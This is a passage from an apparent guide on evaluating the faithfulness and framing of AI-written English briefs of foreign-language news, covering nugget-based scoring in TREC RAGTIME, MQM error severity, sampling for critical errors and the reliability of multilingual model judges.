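Both translations need a note. "Down with America" omits the word "death", and the reader may need to know that the crowd used it. The literal version can look like a specific threat, especially if a model condenses it to "crowds called for the killing of Americans". It is better to keep the usual translation, attribute it to the people chanting and explain once that it is a long-established slogan. A change in the usual chants deserves more attention than the slogan itself. Here the "compromisers" were presumably Iranians willing to make a deal, and an official preparing for talks would want to know that the crowd had turned against them.

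### When a government publishes different versions

Sometimes a brief and its source seem to differ because a government has published more than one version of a text. The April ceasefire rested partly on a 10-point Iranian plan, which President Trump called a workable basis for negotiation. Mroue and colleagues reported that the Persian version included the phrase "acceptance of enrichment", meaning Iran could continue to enrich uranium. The English versions that Iranian diplomats gave to journalists did not contain the phrase. Trump called the Persian version fraudulent. Middle East Eye (2026) also noted discrepancies between the English and Persian releases.

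The Farsi plan includes an enrichment clause that is missing from the English plan, so faithful briefs of the two plans would differ. An official who received only one brief would misunderstand the dispute. A checker could make things worse by comparing the Farsi-based brief with the English text and deleting the enrichment clause as a hallucination.

Some of the 10-point plans Iran released may be successive drafts rather than translations of each other, so differences between them are not enough to conclude that Iran wrote one plan and softened it for foreigners. *What does the Iran ceasefire deal mean?* (Weissert, 2026) reported that Iran released a series of these plans and that the differences often seemed to depend on the language. A day later, *The cease-fire that wasn't* (Weissert, 2026) reported the White House's account that Trump had thrown out Iran's original plan and that Iran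 had then offered an "entirely different" one.

A brief on such a document should name the version, its publisher and its date. If there are several versions, the differences are newsworthy, and the brief can report them without explaining them: "The Farsi version includes US acceptance of enrichment, but the English version given to journalists does not." The system must not merge the versions into one plan that nobody published.

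Small qualifiers also matter in these texts. Iran's Supreme National Security Council claimed that the United States had "in principle" committed to a list of points, including the withdrawal of all its combat forces from the region. A brief that dropped the council and "in principle" would report the withdrawal as a firm American commitment.

### Does the language of the request change the framing?

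A chatbot may answer a political question differently in different languages, so an office might worry that requesting briefs in English will slant them toward English-language views. The evidence described earlier comes from question answering, where the model can draw on different sources. For example, it can follow either of two conflicting Wikipedia articles or cite different sources about Iran.

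None of those studies gave a model a single text and changed only the language of the instructions. Ryu and colleagues compared summaries of the same article in different languages, but their scores measured quality and factual errors, not framing. These studies therefore don't show that the language of a request changes the framing of a brief based on a fixed text. The effect is probably smaller when the text is fixed, because the model has less material to choose from.

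An office can test this easily. It can request several English briefs of the same Persian article with instructions in English and several with the same instructions in Persian, then mark all the briefs for the six features. It needs several of each because two briefs from an identical prompt will also differ.

### When reframing helps the reader

Some reframing is useful. Every brief has to change the proportions of its source, and an official interested in inspections is right to want them first even if the newspaper mentioned them last. Removing slant can also help. The browser summaries in the study by Xia and colleagues were clearer than the articles and contained less clickbait, which may be useful to someone who has to read 50 partisan articles. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring a summary to its reader can make it more relevant.

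Officials often need to know the tone of a source. Governments choose carefully between "regret", "protest" and "condemn", and a state newspaper that suddenly becomes angry about a neighbouring country may be preparing its readers for something. A tool that softens all strong language would hide that change. Readers of the brief usually can't tell that the tone has been softened, so they can't allow for it.

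**A brief can reasonably reorder the source's points and change how much space each gets to suit the reader's question, but it shouldn't change how certain a claim is, who made it, or who is said to have done what.** Loaded words from the source belong in the brief if they tell the reader something, but they should be in quotation marks and attributed to whoever used them. The brief shouldn't add loaded words of its own. If two parties dispute what happened, it should give both accounts close together, with their main claims intact, whatever the reader's question.

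### A marking sheet

The following passage is invented. It stands for a literal translation of part of a foreign news report:

> Three fishermen died early on Tuesday when a patrol boat collided with their boat two miles off the disputed island. The coast guard said that the fishermen had ignored two radio warnings to turn back. Their union said that the patrol boat had rammed them without warning, and that both survivors had told it so. The foreign ministry, which called the deaths regrettable, has opened an inquiry and expects to publish the results within a month.

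A model produces this brief:

> A coast guard crackdown off the disputed island left three fishermen dead on Tuesday after their boat ignored repeated warnings. The foreign ministry has opened an inquiry. A union disputes the account.

The number of dead, the day, the place and the inquiry are all correct. The checker fills in one row for each feature, copying the words from both texts so that someone else can review the decision. When a speaker of the source language is available, the second column should also include the original wording.

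| Feature | Source | Brief | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The coast guard "said" they had ignored warnings | They "ignored" warnings | Serious: a disputed claim became a fact |
| Attribution | Each account has a named source | Nobody is named for the warnings | Serious |
| Agency | A patrol boat collided with the fishermen's boat | A "crackdown" left them dead, after they ignored warnings | Serious: the collision has gone |
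| Loaded words | "Collided"; "rammed", from the union | "Crackdown", from nobody | Serious: the model added it |
| Order | The two accounts stand side by side | The coast guard's is in the first sentence, the union's in the last | Moderate |
| Proportion | The union's account includes the survivors | Five words, with none of what the union said | Serious |

The shifts don't all favour the same side. "Crackdown" makes the coast guard look aggressive, while "ignored repeated warnings" puts the blame on the fishermen. Someone judging the overall slant might decide the two balance out, and a tone score would probably be negative for both texts, showing no change. An official from the fishermen's country who relied on this brief could publicly accept that the fishermen had been warned, which is the point in dispute.

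A corrected version is 11 words longer:

> Three fishermen died on Tuesday when a patrol boat collided with theirs off the disputed island. The coast guard said the fishermen had ignored two warnings, while their union said the patrol boat rammed them without warning. The foreign ministry has opened an inquiry.

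## Scoring a brief against its foreign-language sources

A marking sheet shows what is wrong with one brief. To compare two systems, or a new model with the old one, an office needs a score that it can calculate the same way for many briefs. Word-overlap scores are unsuitable because a missing "not" barely changes them. People who can read the sources have to do the grading, at least until the office knows how far it can trust a program to do it.

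The most developed method comes from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which systems wrote English reports from Chinese, Persian or Russian news. The RAGTIME track, the contest mentioned earlier, followed in 2025, with about a million articles each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. People graded reports of up to 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words), about the length of a half-page brief. But the systems also had to find their own sources, so a low score can come from a bad search as well as a bad summary.

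### How ARGUE grades a report

Both tracks used the ARGUE framework from *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024). Before grading, an assessor lists nuggets, each with its acceptable answers, and links every answer to the documents that contain it. The assessor then grades the report sentence by sentence.

| What the assessor finds | Effect on the score |
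|---|---|
| The sentence cites a document that doesn't support it | Penalty |
| The cited document supports it, and it answers a nugget | Reward |
| The cited document supports it, but it answers no nugget | None |
| It has no citation and needs none, like an introduction | None |
| It needs a citation and has none | Penalty the first time the claim appears |
| It says that the sources lack some piece of information | Reward if that gap is on the list of nuggets, otherwise a penalty |

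The last row is useful for briefs because the sentence an official most needs may be one like "none of the sources says who gave the order."

A correct sentence that answers no nugget doesn't affect the score, because Mayfield and colleagues regard nuggets as "opinion, not fact". They don't want to punish a system for including information that another assessor might have listed as a nugget.

In the worked example, a Hollywood reporter asks when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the record for the highest-grossing film, and what the studios did to bring audiences back. The report has 16 sentences. Five earn a reward and the other 11 have no effect, so its precision is 5 out of 5, or 1.0. But three of those five answer the same question, so the report covers only three of the five nuggets, a recall of 0.6. It omits the years when *Avatar* first took the record and later regained it,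 which the reporter had asked for.

Precision also depends on how the assessor treats sentences without citations. Nine of the report's 16 sentences have none. Counting only the sentences that a cited document supports would give the same report a precision of 7 out of 16, or 0.44.

### From a foreign article to an English question

In the NeuCLIR pilot, each report drew on news in a single foreign language. RAGTIME reports could draw on all four languages, but each assessor could read only English and one other. The organizers therefore divided the work into four phases.

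In phase 1, assessors judged documents that the reports cited or the search systems ranked highly. They marked a document very valuable if its information belonged in the opening paragraph of a report, and valuable if it belonged further down. They highlighted the useful passages and translated the important facts into English, wording each one so that it made sense without the article.

In phase 2, an assessor decided which questions a good report should answer for the person who requested it. The assessor chose facts from the English list that helped answer those questions and turned the facts into nuggets.

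To check the citations in Phase 3, someone who could read each document's language compared the document with every sentence that cited it and marked the sentence as fully, partially or not supported. Only full support counted, and each cited document had to support the whole sentence by itself. The task required 25,032 of these judgments, but a mistake in assigning the work left about a third undone, and a model that was right about four times in five made the missing judgments.

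In phase 4, assessors read 24,399 sentences from the reports and found a nugget in 9,485 of them. A nugget counted as covered only if the sentence had also passed the citation check.

Translating the key facts into English lets everyone use one standard. Suppose an Arabic article says when a ministry might suspend inspections, and a Russian article names the officials who said so. Someone who reads neither language can see both facts on the list, decide that the brief's reader needs them, and write a question for each. Phase 4 doesn't require a foreign language either. Without the shared list, the Arabic and Russian readers would each have their own idea of what the report should contain, and neither would know what the other's articles offered.

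In this arrangement, a mistranslation in phase 1 becomes part of the standard. If the Arabic reader writes "end" instead of "suspend", an accurate report will not get credit for that nugget. The citation check may not reveal the mistake, because the organizers mostly assigned the check to the same people who had read the documents in phase 1. An office with two speakers of a language could have one of them check the facts the other wrote in English before anyone writes questions.

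Even careful assessors in the pilot missed crucial facts. Their lists averaged about 14 questions, but on average a report based on Persian news still contained 1.9 supported facts that they agreed were crucial and hadn't listed. The figure was 1.6 for Chinese and 0.6 for Russian. About a quarter of the questions had no answer in the Persian collection, compared with about 6 percent in the Russian. A brief based only on the Persian press can therefore have low coverage because the press didn't report the answers. An office should check which questions its sources can answer before attributing low coverage to the model.

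Writing nuggets by hand is slow, and researchers are trying to automate it, as in *DoGMaTiQ* (2026). Mayfield and colleagues want people to write the nuggets, so that systems don't earn high scores simply by agreeing with another model.

### The three scores

RAGTIME used simpler measures than the table of penalties and rewards. Sentence support $S$ and nugget coverage $C$ are

$$S = \frac{\text{sentences that their cited documents fully support}}{\text{all sentences}}, \qquad C = \frac{\text{nuggets stated correctly with a valid citation}}{\text{all nuggets}}.$$

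Their harmonic mean, called F1, combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2SC}{S + C}.$$

F1, the harmonic mean of support and coverage, stays close to the lower of the two, so a system has to do well on both to score well. A brief that contains one correct sentence, covering one of 16 nuggets, has a support of 1 and a coverage of 0.06. The ordinary average is 0.53, but F1 is 0.12.

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) also divides the number of nuggets covered by the number of sentences. This measure, nugget density, suits briefs because a busy reader benefits from getting the same eight facts in five sentences instead of ten.

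### What the systems scored

Thirteen teams submitted 125 runs to RAGTIME. A run is one system's output for all the requests, and 61 of the runs consisted of reports. Lawrie and colleagues give human scores for the short reports on 34 requests, which had an average of 16 nugget questions each. Some teams used all four languages, while others chose a version of the task with only English news. The medians in the table are calculated from the published scores, and each "best" figure is the highest score on that measure by any system.

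| Task | | Sentence support | Nugget coverage | F1 as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four languages (47 runs) | Best | 0.643 | 0.232 | 0.145 |
| | Median | 0.432 | 0.161 | 0.102 |
| English only (11 fully scored runs) | Best | 0.530 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| | Median | 0.386 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The system with the best coverage included fewer than a quarter of the facts the assessors wanted. In the system with the best citation support, more than a third of the sentences failed the citation check. No system came first on both measures. These human scores are hard to reconcile with Lawrie and colleagues' conclusion that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems that make reasonable checks. However, a failed sentence isn't necessarily false. If one cited article supports the first half of a sentence and another supports the second half, the sentence fails, even though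 a reader with both articles could confirm all of it.

The published F1 figures are probably too low by a factor of two. The best system has a published F1 of 0.145, but its support of 0.550 and coverage of 0.227 give 0.32 in the F1 formula. Lawrie and colleagues averaged their scores over the requests, which can lower F1 somewhat. But they averaged a set of automatic scores the same way, and the published F1 for this system there is only 7 percent below the formula's result. If someone left out the formula's factor of 2 when calculating the human scores, the corrected best F1 would be 0.29.

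Different versions of the scoring can also give very different results for the same system. In NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), the team behind the best English-only system reports an official F1 of 0.421, while the table lists a human score of 0.107. In the NeuCLIR pilot, the best reports scored close to 0.9 on the main ARGUE measure, although all of them covered fewer than half of the nuggets. Anyone who quotes a single figure to a buyer should say how the assessors calculated it.

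These results can't show whether foreign sources make reports worse. No team did both tasks, and 10 of the 11 English-only runs came from one team whose reports covered almost nothing. The best four-language system did better than the best English-only one, but the two had different articles to draw on.

A good score also doesn't prove that a system used its foreign sources. In the four-language task, the short reports by the team from the IDA Center for Computing Sciences cited only English articles, yet its best run had a published F1 of 0.084, not far below the median of 0.102. All the other teams in that task also cited more articles in English than in any other language, although the four collections were the same size. An office that wants to know what the Russian press is saying should therefore also count the Russian citations.

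### One reversed negation

Suppose an official has to decide whether to walk out of talks. The brief has ten sentences, and the assessors have listed 16 nuggets. The cited documents support eight of the sentences, and the brief covers eight of the nuggets, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} = 0.62.$$

If one sentence in the brief said that the ministry "rules out" suspending inspections, instead of not ruling it out, the official would conclude that walking out carries no risk. The brief would lose one supported sentence and one nugget, and its F1 would fall to 0.54. The table compares it with a brief that has no such error but covers two fewer minor points.

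| Brief | Sentences supported | Nuggets covered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 10 | 8 of 16 | 0.62 |
| Negation reversed on the decisive point | 7 of 10 | 7 of 16 | 0.54 |
| Two minor points missing | 8 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 0.51 |

A brief with a dangerous error, such as a reversed negation, can score higher than one that is only less complete. The error also barely changes an office's average across many briefs. If 100 briefs each score 0.62 and one is then changed to reverse a negation, the average falls by less than 0.001.

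Mayfield and colleagues let assessors weight some nuggets more heavily, which helps a little. If the decisive nugget counts five times as much as any other, the original scores 0.69 and the reversed version 0.47. But a system can still recover the lost score by covering more of the minor points, which don't help an official who has been told the opposite of what the ministry said.

### Giving serious errors more weight

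Translators already grade errors by severity. Their most widely used scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an evaluator records the type and severity of each error. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) give its default settings in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*. A neutral remark costs nothing, a minor error costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. Errors are critical if they make the whole text unfit for its purpose or risk serious physical, financial or reputational harm. If all types of error have the same weight, the basic score is

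$$Q = 100\left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 25\,n_{\text{critical}}}{W}\right),$$

where $W$ is the number of words and each $n$ is a number of errors.

The weights are a convention, and other schemes use different ones. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 10 points for a critical error. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets much larger penalties for errors by outside translators.

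| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Minor errors that cost as much as one critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation study | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| MQM default | 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 30 |

In the Parliament's scheme, a single critical error of normal weight lowers the mark from 100 to 0 if the sample has 1,500 characters or fewer. That would suit a short brief, but in a sample of 15,000 characters the same error lowers the mark only to 90.

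MQM has the same difficulty with long samples. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, a translation passes if it has no more than 10 penalty points per 1,000 words. A 150-word brief would then be allowed only 1.5 points, so two misspelled names would fail it, as would a reversed negation. But if an office scored 67 such briefs together, about 10,000 words, they would be allowed 100 points. Four critical errors, at 25 points each, would total 100, and the whole set would still pass.

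A reversed negation is worse than any number of spelling mistakes, so **a critical error should fail the brief whatever else is in it, and the office should count such failures separately from the average score.** Lommel and colleagues report that many translation quality systems already have such a rule. Weights are still useful for comparing briefs that have passed.

An office has to adapt MQM before using it on briefs. In a translation, any omission is an error, but in a brief an omission should count only if the missing fact is on the list of nuggets. One aim of W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* is to update the standard for generative AI, but that update, like the current standard, concerns translation quality.

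The evaluator also needs to know what decision the brief is for. Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, points out that even a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage. "The troops, who crossed the border, have withdrawn" means that all the troops have gone. Without the commas, the sentence leaves open whether other troops remain. This difference might not matter in a history of the conflict, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to reopen a road.

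Trained linguists often disagree about how severe an error in a single sentence is, and Lommel and colleagues attribute this to the nature of language rather than to the linguists' failings. It therefore helps to list, before anyone reads the brief, the mistakes that would be critical for this decision. For the talks, the list might include a wrong condition, a wrong date and any change in what the ministry threatens to do.

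### How many briefs to check

Once an office counts critical errors separately, it needs to know how many briefs to check. Finding none in a small sample is less reassuring than it seems. If the true rate of critical errors is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen briefs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004) deal with the same problem in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, where a small trial of a new treatment finds no harmful effects. They look for the highest rate that remains plausible after a clean result. At 95 percent confidence, this is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5 percent of the time:

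$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean briefs, with no critical error found | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 34 | 8.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row matches the number of requests assessed in RAGTIME. A system that made no critical error on any of them could still make one in every 12 reports. After 100 briefs without a critical error, the rate could still be 3 percent, which would mean three bad briefs every two days in an office that produces 50 a day. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the office needs about 300 briefs without a critical error. If one of them contains a critical error, that brief still counts, and the office needs about 470 in total with no further error.

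If every brief checked is clean, dividing 3 by the number of briefs gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that this "rule of 3" also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For briefs, the natural subgroups are languages and types of source. Suppose an office checks 300 briefs, 50 each from newspapers and from television in Russian, Arabic and Persian. If all 300 are clean, the overall error rate for that mix is probably below 1 percent. But the rate for Persian television could still be nearly 6 percent, because only 50 briefs came from it. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 percent in each of the six groups would take about 1,800 clean briefs. At 20 minutes each, people who read the languages would need 600 hours to check them.

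Few offices have the resources to do that for every language, so they should start with the combinations that inform the most serious decisions. They should choose the briefs at random, because the error rate will be too high if analysts send in only briefs that look suspicious and too low if they send in only those they are proud of. The result applies only to the system tested, and clean briefs from an old model are weak evidence that a new one is faithful.

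The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every critical error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for a drug's harmful effects when they report finding none. If checkers notice only half of the critical errors, 100 apparently clean briefs are compatible with a rate of nearly 6 percent, and the office needs about 600 to rule out a rate above 1 percent. Half is a plausible figure, since the doctors mentioned earlier caught only a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages. An office can measure its own checkers by planting known errors in some briefs and counting how many they find.

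### What the score leaves out

A brief can score well while distorting the framing of its sources. A strict reader will mark a sentence as unsupported if it presents the coast guard's claim as fact. But neither sentence support nor nugget coverage measures the order of the points or the space each side gets. A brief that gives the coast guard's version three accurate sentences and the union's version half a sentence can still earn full marks on both measures.

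The score can also hide disagreements between sources. If two newspapers report different death tolls, an assessor may accept either number as the answer to "How many people died?" In RAGTIME, any one accepted answer earned full credit, so a report that mentioned only the lower toll would lose nothing. Mayfield and colleagues let the assessor decide whether to treat such figures as one answer. Treating them as one may be reasonable for a general account of a disaster, but Mayfield and colleagues say the assessor might need to keep them separate for a report on how different outlets covered it. For a brief, a separate question about whether the sources agree would reveal that the disagreement had been left out.

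ARGUE assumes that the source documents are truthful, so it does not detect errors in them. A brief can therefore pass the citation check even if it repeats as fact state television's false claim that a base was destroyed. The assessor can partly guard against this by wording the nugget carefully. The broadcaster's claim would count as an answer to "What happened to the base?", whereas "What did state television say happened to the base?" requires the brief to attribute the claim.

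## Using a model to judge briefs in many languages

A model judge can grade briefs far faster than people who read the source languages, but its grades are only useful if the office knows how often they are wrong in each language. A judge that works well on briefs based on Russian sources may miss most of the errors in briefs based on Burmese sources.

Researchers rarely study how models judge text in many languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on language technology that mention model judges, but only 33 used them on several languages or on low-resource ones. In those 33 papers, researchers tended to trust the judges too much, and most of the papers relied on a single judge.

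### Three kinds of judge

Older scores based on word overlap can't compare an English brief with a Persian article, and they work badly in languages that build words from many parts. They treat the Turkish *evlerimizden* ("from our houses") and *evlerimiz* ("our houses") as unrelated words. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) notes that such languages produce many word forms that each occur rarely. By 2022 researchers were also asking people directly whether summaries were faithful. The mFACE dataset from that year contains these judgments, the machine-written summaries, and the original news articles in many languages.

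Newer judges compare the summary with the source itself. The table shows how each kind of judge would handle the brief "The ministry will suspend inspections" when the source says that the ministry does not rule out suspending them.

| Kind of judge | How it works | Result for this brief |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Decides whether the source implies each sentence | The source does not imply "will suspend", so the sentence fails |
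| Question-answering check | Answers the same questions from the brief and from the source, then compares the answers | "Will inspections stop?" gets "yes" from the brief and "possibly" from the source |
| Language model with a rubric | Follows written definitions of each kind of error | Reports that a possibility became a plan |

An entailment model usually gives no reason for its verdict, and it can fail when a sentence combines facts from distant parts of a long article. A question-answering check finds only the errors its questions cover. Questions taken from the brief can expose an invented fact, but exposing an omission requires questions taken from the source. A language model with a rubric is the most flexible of the three because an office can change the instructions without training a model, but even small changes to the instructions can change the grades.

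### Translating the source for the judge

An office can translate the source into English and use an English judge, or use a judge that compares the foreign source with the English brief directly. Many judges were trained only on English data, which is a reason to translate. But if the judge is given the same translation the brief was written from, it will miss every mistranslation, as an English-speaking checker would.

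Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, tested both options, along with a method of training small judges that they call STEMF. Labels from people are expensive, so STEMF has a model produce its own training data:

1. The model summarizes an article. It also rewrites the article so that each sentence contradicts the original, and summarizes the rewritten version.
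2. Sentences from the normal summary count as faithful to the original article, and sentences from the other summary count as unfaithful.
3. The judge grades each sentence and explains its verdict. If the verdict is wrong, it gets up to two more attempts.
4. The judge trains on the explanations that led to correct verdicts, and the process starts again.

The team measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passing faithful texts and catching unfaithful ones:

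$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faithful texts passed}}{\text{all faithful texts}} + \frac{\text{unfaithful texts caught}}{\text{all unfaithful texts}}\right).$$

A judge that passes everything scores 50 percent, however rare the errors are.

STEMF raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 65.1 to 77.4 percent, and for the larger Gemma-2-9B from 75.6 to 78.5 percent. MiniCheck, a strong judge trained only on English, scored 76.1 percent. The table's scores after translation are Gemma's original scores plus the changes that Alfano and colleagues report.

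| Judge | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 67.9 | 73.8 | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| The same, after translation into English | 65.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B with STEMF | 70.6 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 81.4 |
| MiniCheck | 71.5 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 76.1 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 76.7 |

Training helped Gemma in all four languages, while translation helped only in Hindi. The other three untrained models that the team tested with translation also did better in Hindi, probably because they handle Hindi poorly. Across all four models, translation lowered the score in nine of the 12 comparisons in German, Spanish and French.

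The untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest average, at 80.0, so an office that can run a large general model may gain little by training a small one. If it does train one, English articles are good training data even for judging other languages. Training on them raised accuracy by an average of 7.8 points across five models, compared with 6.2 for a mix of languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone.

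Han, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Efficient Multilingual Text Summarization Meta-Evaluation*, provide weak evidence for translating a real Persian article before judging a brief of it. They tested older scores in 30 languages, and most agreed better with people after translation into English, which seems to contradict the finding on translation. But they had made their foreign texts by translating English ones, so translating them back recovered much of the original wording. The test also measured whether summaries contained the important points, not whether they were faithful.

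The STEMF results are also limited because all the scores in the table come from question answering based on Wikipedia articles. On Arabic news summaries, training slightly lowered Gemma's score, from 72.8 to 72.0. Each text was also in the same language as its source, unlike an English brief of a Persian article. For now, it seems best to give a strong judge the original if it handles the language well, and a separate translation if it doesn't.

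### Agreement with people in English and Chinese

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces MSumBench, a test set built from 150 English documents, including news, government reports and meetings, and their Chinese translations. People checked summaries in both languages sentence by sentence. The table shows how closely four judges' faithfulness scores matched the human scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

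| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Every judge agreed with the human annotators less in Chinese than in English. Careless labeling probably doesn't explain the gap, because the annotators agreed with each other slightly more in Chinese. The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the language, since Qwen agreed with the annotators more in Chinese than Llama did in English.

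Chinese is among the best-resourced languages, so the gap could be wider elsewhere. In 2024, a small pilot by Forde and colleagues in English, Chinese and Indonesian found common automatic scores unreliable, especially outside English. *Beyond N-Grams* points out that three languages are too few to represent the rest. Both studies used judges that are now old, and today's leading models probably do better, but an office shouldn't assume that the gap between languages has closed.

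Some judge models also score their own summaries differently than other judges do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own higher, and Llama scored its own lower. Using one model to write the briefs and another to judge them is safer.

Models that summarized well in this study generally judged well too, with a correlation of 0.71. But Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) warn in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* that a model's ability to write in a language doesn't predict how reliably it judges in that language. An office's best model for writing Persian may therefore not be its best judge of Persian.

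### English reports and their foreign sources

The RAGTIME contest is closer to the work of a briefing office, because its judges had to compare an English sentence with an article that might be in Arabic, Chinese or Russian.

Of the 25,032 citation judgments, GPT-5 Mini made the 7,961 that people had not completed. Lawrie and colleagues tested it on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, and found a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814. If these figures refer to the verdict "supported" and half the sample was supported, the model wrongly accepted about 92 of the 500 unsupported pairs and rejected about 93 of the 500 supported ones.

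Those error rates would cause more trouble in an office whose briefs are mostly accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported. The judge would catch about 82 of them and miss 18, but it would also flag about 167 of the 900 good sentences. Two out of three flags would be false alarms, and staff might stop taking them seriously. (People may not do much better. When the organizers checked a small sample of the human judgments, they found a similar level of agreement.)

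RAGTIME also tested Auto-ARGUE, a program that uses a Llama 3 model to grade whole reports against nuggets written by people. Lawrie and colleagues compared its ranking of systems with the human ranking using Kendall's tau ($\tau$), which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs of systems in the same order.

| Score | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
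|---|---|---|
| Sentence support | 0.663 | 83% |
| F1 | 0.622 | 81% |
| Nugget coverage | 0.549 | 77% |

Auto-ARGUE and people disagreed about how to rank some systems even when the scores weren't close. A variant of the measure that largely ignores near-ties gave a lower figure for F1, 0.496. Auto-ARGUE ranked one system, *genaius-question*, 15th in the four-language task, but people ranked it about 40th of 47.

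Auto-ARGUE also gave much higher scores than people did. It gave the system that people ranked first a nugget coverage of 0.498, while people gave it 0.227. Auto-ARGUE can help a developer find the weakest of several systems, but an office shouldn't quote its scores as the share of supported sentences or covered facts.

### Near-perfect scores in ten languages

A judge can also fail by giving almost everything top marks. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues extracted the text from screenshots of software, and professional translators translated it into nine more languages. Three models summarized each version in its own language, and GPT-4.1 graded the summaries from 1 to 10. For each model, the average faithfulness score varied by at most 0.12 across the ten languages. The average score for avoiding hallucinations was never below 9.95.

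This is the result mentioned earlier as a sign that language now matters less for strong models. That is plausible for these summaries, because the languages were all well-resourced, including German, Japanese and Korean, and a screenshot contains little text to misunderstand.

The other possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 could not tell good summaries from slightly worse ones. The English results support this. Eight models summarized 445 contracts, and their average hallucination scores were within 0.00225 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team checked facts one at a time, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 5 percent wrong and GPT-4o almost none, yet both models' overall hallucination scores rounded to 1.00. If GPT-4.1 missed that difference in English, it could also have missed a similar difference between English and Korean.

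GPT-4.1 did give low hallucination scores in another test, where models had to condense several English documents into 100 words. Their scores fell from about 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. Fahimi and colleagues read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that invented facts were not the main cause. GPT-4.1 had counted omitted details as hallucinations. For example, one summary correctly said that a permit programme "was amended", but GPT-4.1 marked it down for omitting the number and year of the law.

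The second reading seems better supported, but the study can't settle which is right because nobody knew how many errors the summaries in each language contained. The team could have reversed a negation in some of the summaries. If the intact versions had then scored equally across languages, and the altered ones had dropped by equal amounts, that would have been good evidence that language made little difference.

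The drop in scores under compression matters for briefs, which condense their sources just as heavily. An office should have the judge check for false statements and omissions separately. Fahimi and colleagues combined the two in their rubric, defining a perfectly faithful summary as one without distortions or omissions. Changing that wording may not be enough, though, because hallucination scores also fell, even though their definition of hallucination didn't mention omissions.

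Their own remedy is to list the source's facts before grading and mark each one as main or supporting. If a summary contains $M_s$ of the $M_c$ main facts and $S_s$ of the $S_c$ supporting ones, its score is

$$\text{FPS} = \frac{M_s}{M_c}\left(1 - \frac{S_s}{S_c}\right).$$

A list of facts shows much more clearly what a summary left out, but the penalty for including supporting facts suits briefs poorly. If the program marks "if talks fail" as a supporting detail, a brief loses points for keeping the words a negotiator most needs.

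### Judges that change their verdicts

A dependable judge should give a text the same grade whatever language the judge's instructions are in. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested this with guardrails, programs that check whether a chatbot's answers follow a written policy. The team asked three chatbots 30 questions about asylum in English and Farsi. Three guardrails then graded each answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

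| Guardrail | What counted as a changed verdict | Share of answers affected, by chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Glider | A shift of at least 2 points on a five-point scale | 36–53% |
| GPT-5-nano | A change between pass and fail | 10–21% |
| FlowJudge | A shift of at least 2 points on a five-point scale | 0–3.3% |

FlowJudge looks best in the table, but its scores may have been steady only because it was lenient. It scored the chatbot Mistral Small's Farsi answers 1.18 points higher than a Farsi-speaking researcher did, and the same chatbot's English answers 0.43 points higher. A judge that overrates Farsi this way will hide the errors that an English-speaking office can't see. Glider's explanations sometimes cited Farsi names and terms that were not in the answer.

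These results come from one human grader, and the test measured policy compliance, not faithfulness. The team doesn't report how often GPT-5-nano changed its verdict when the policy stayed in the same language, so some of its changes across languages may be random.

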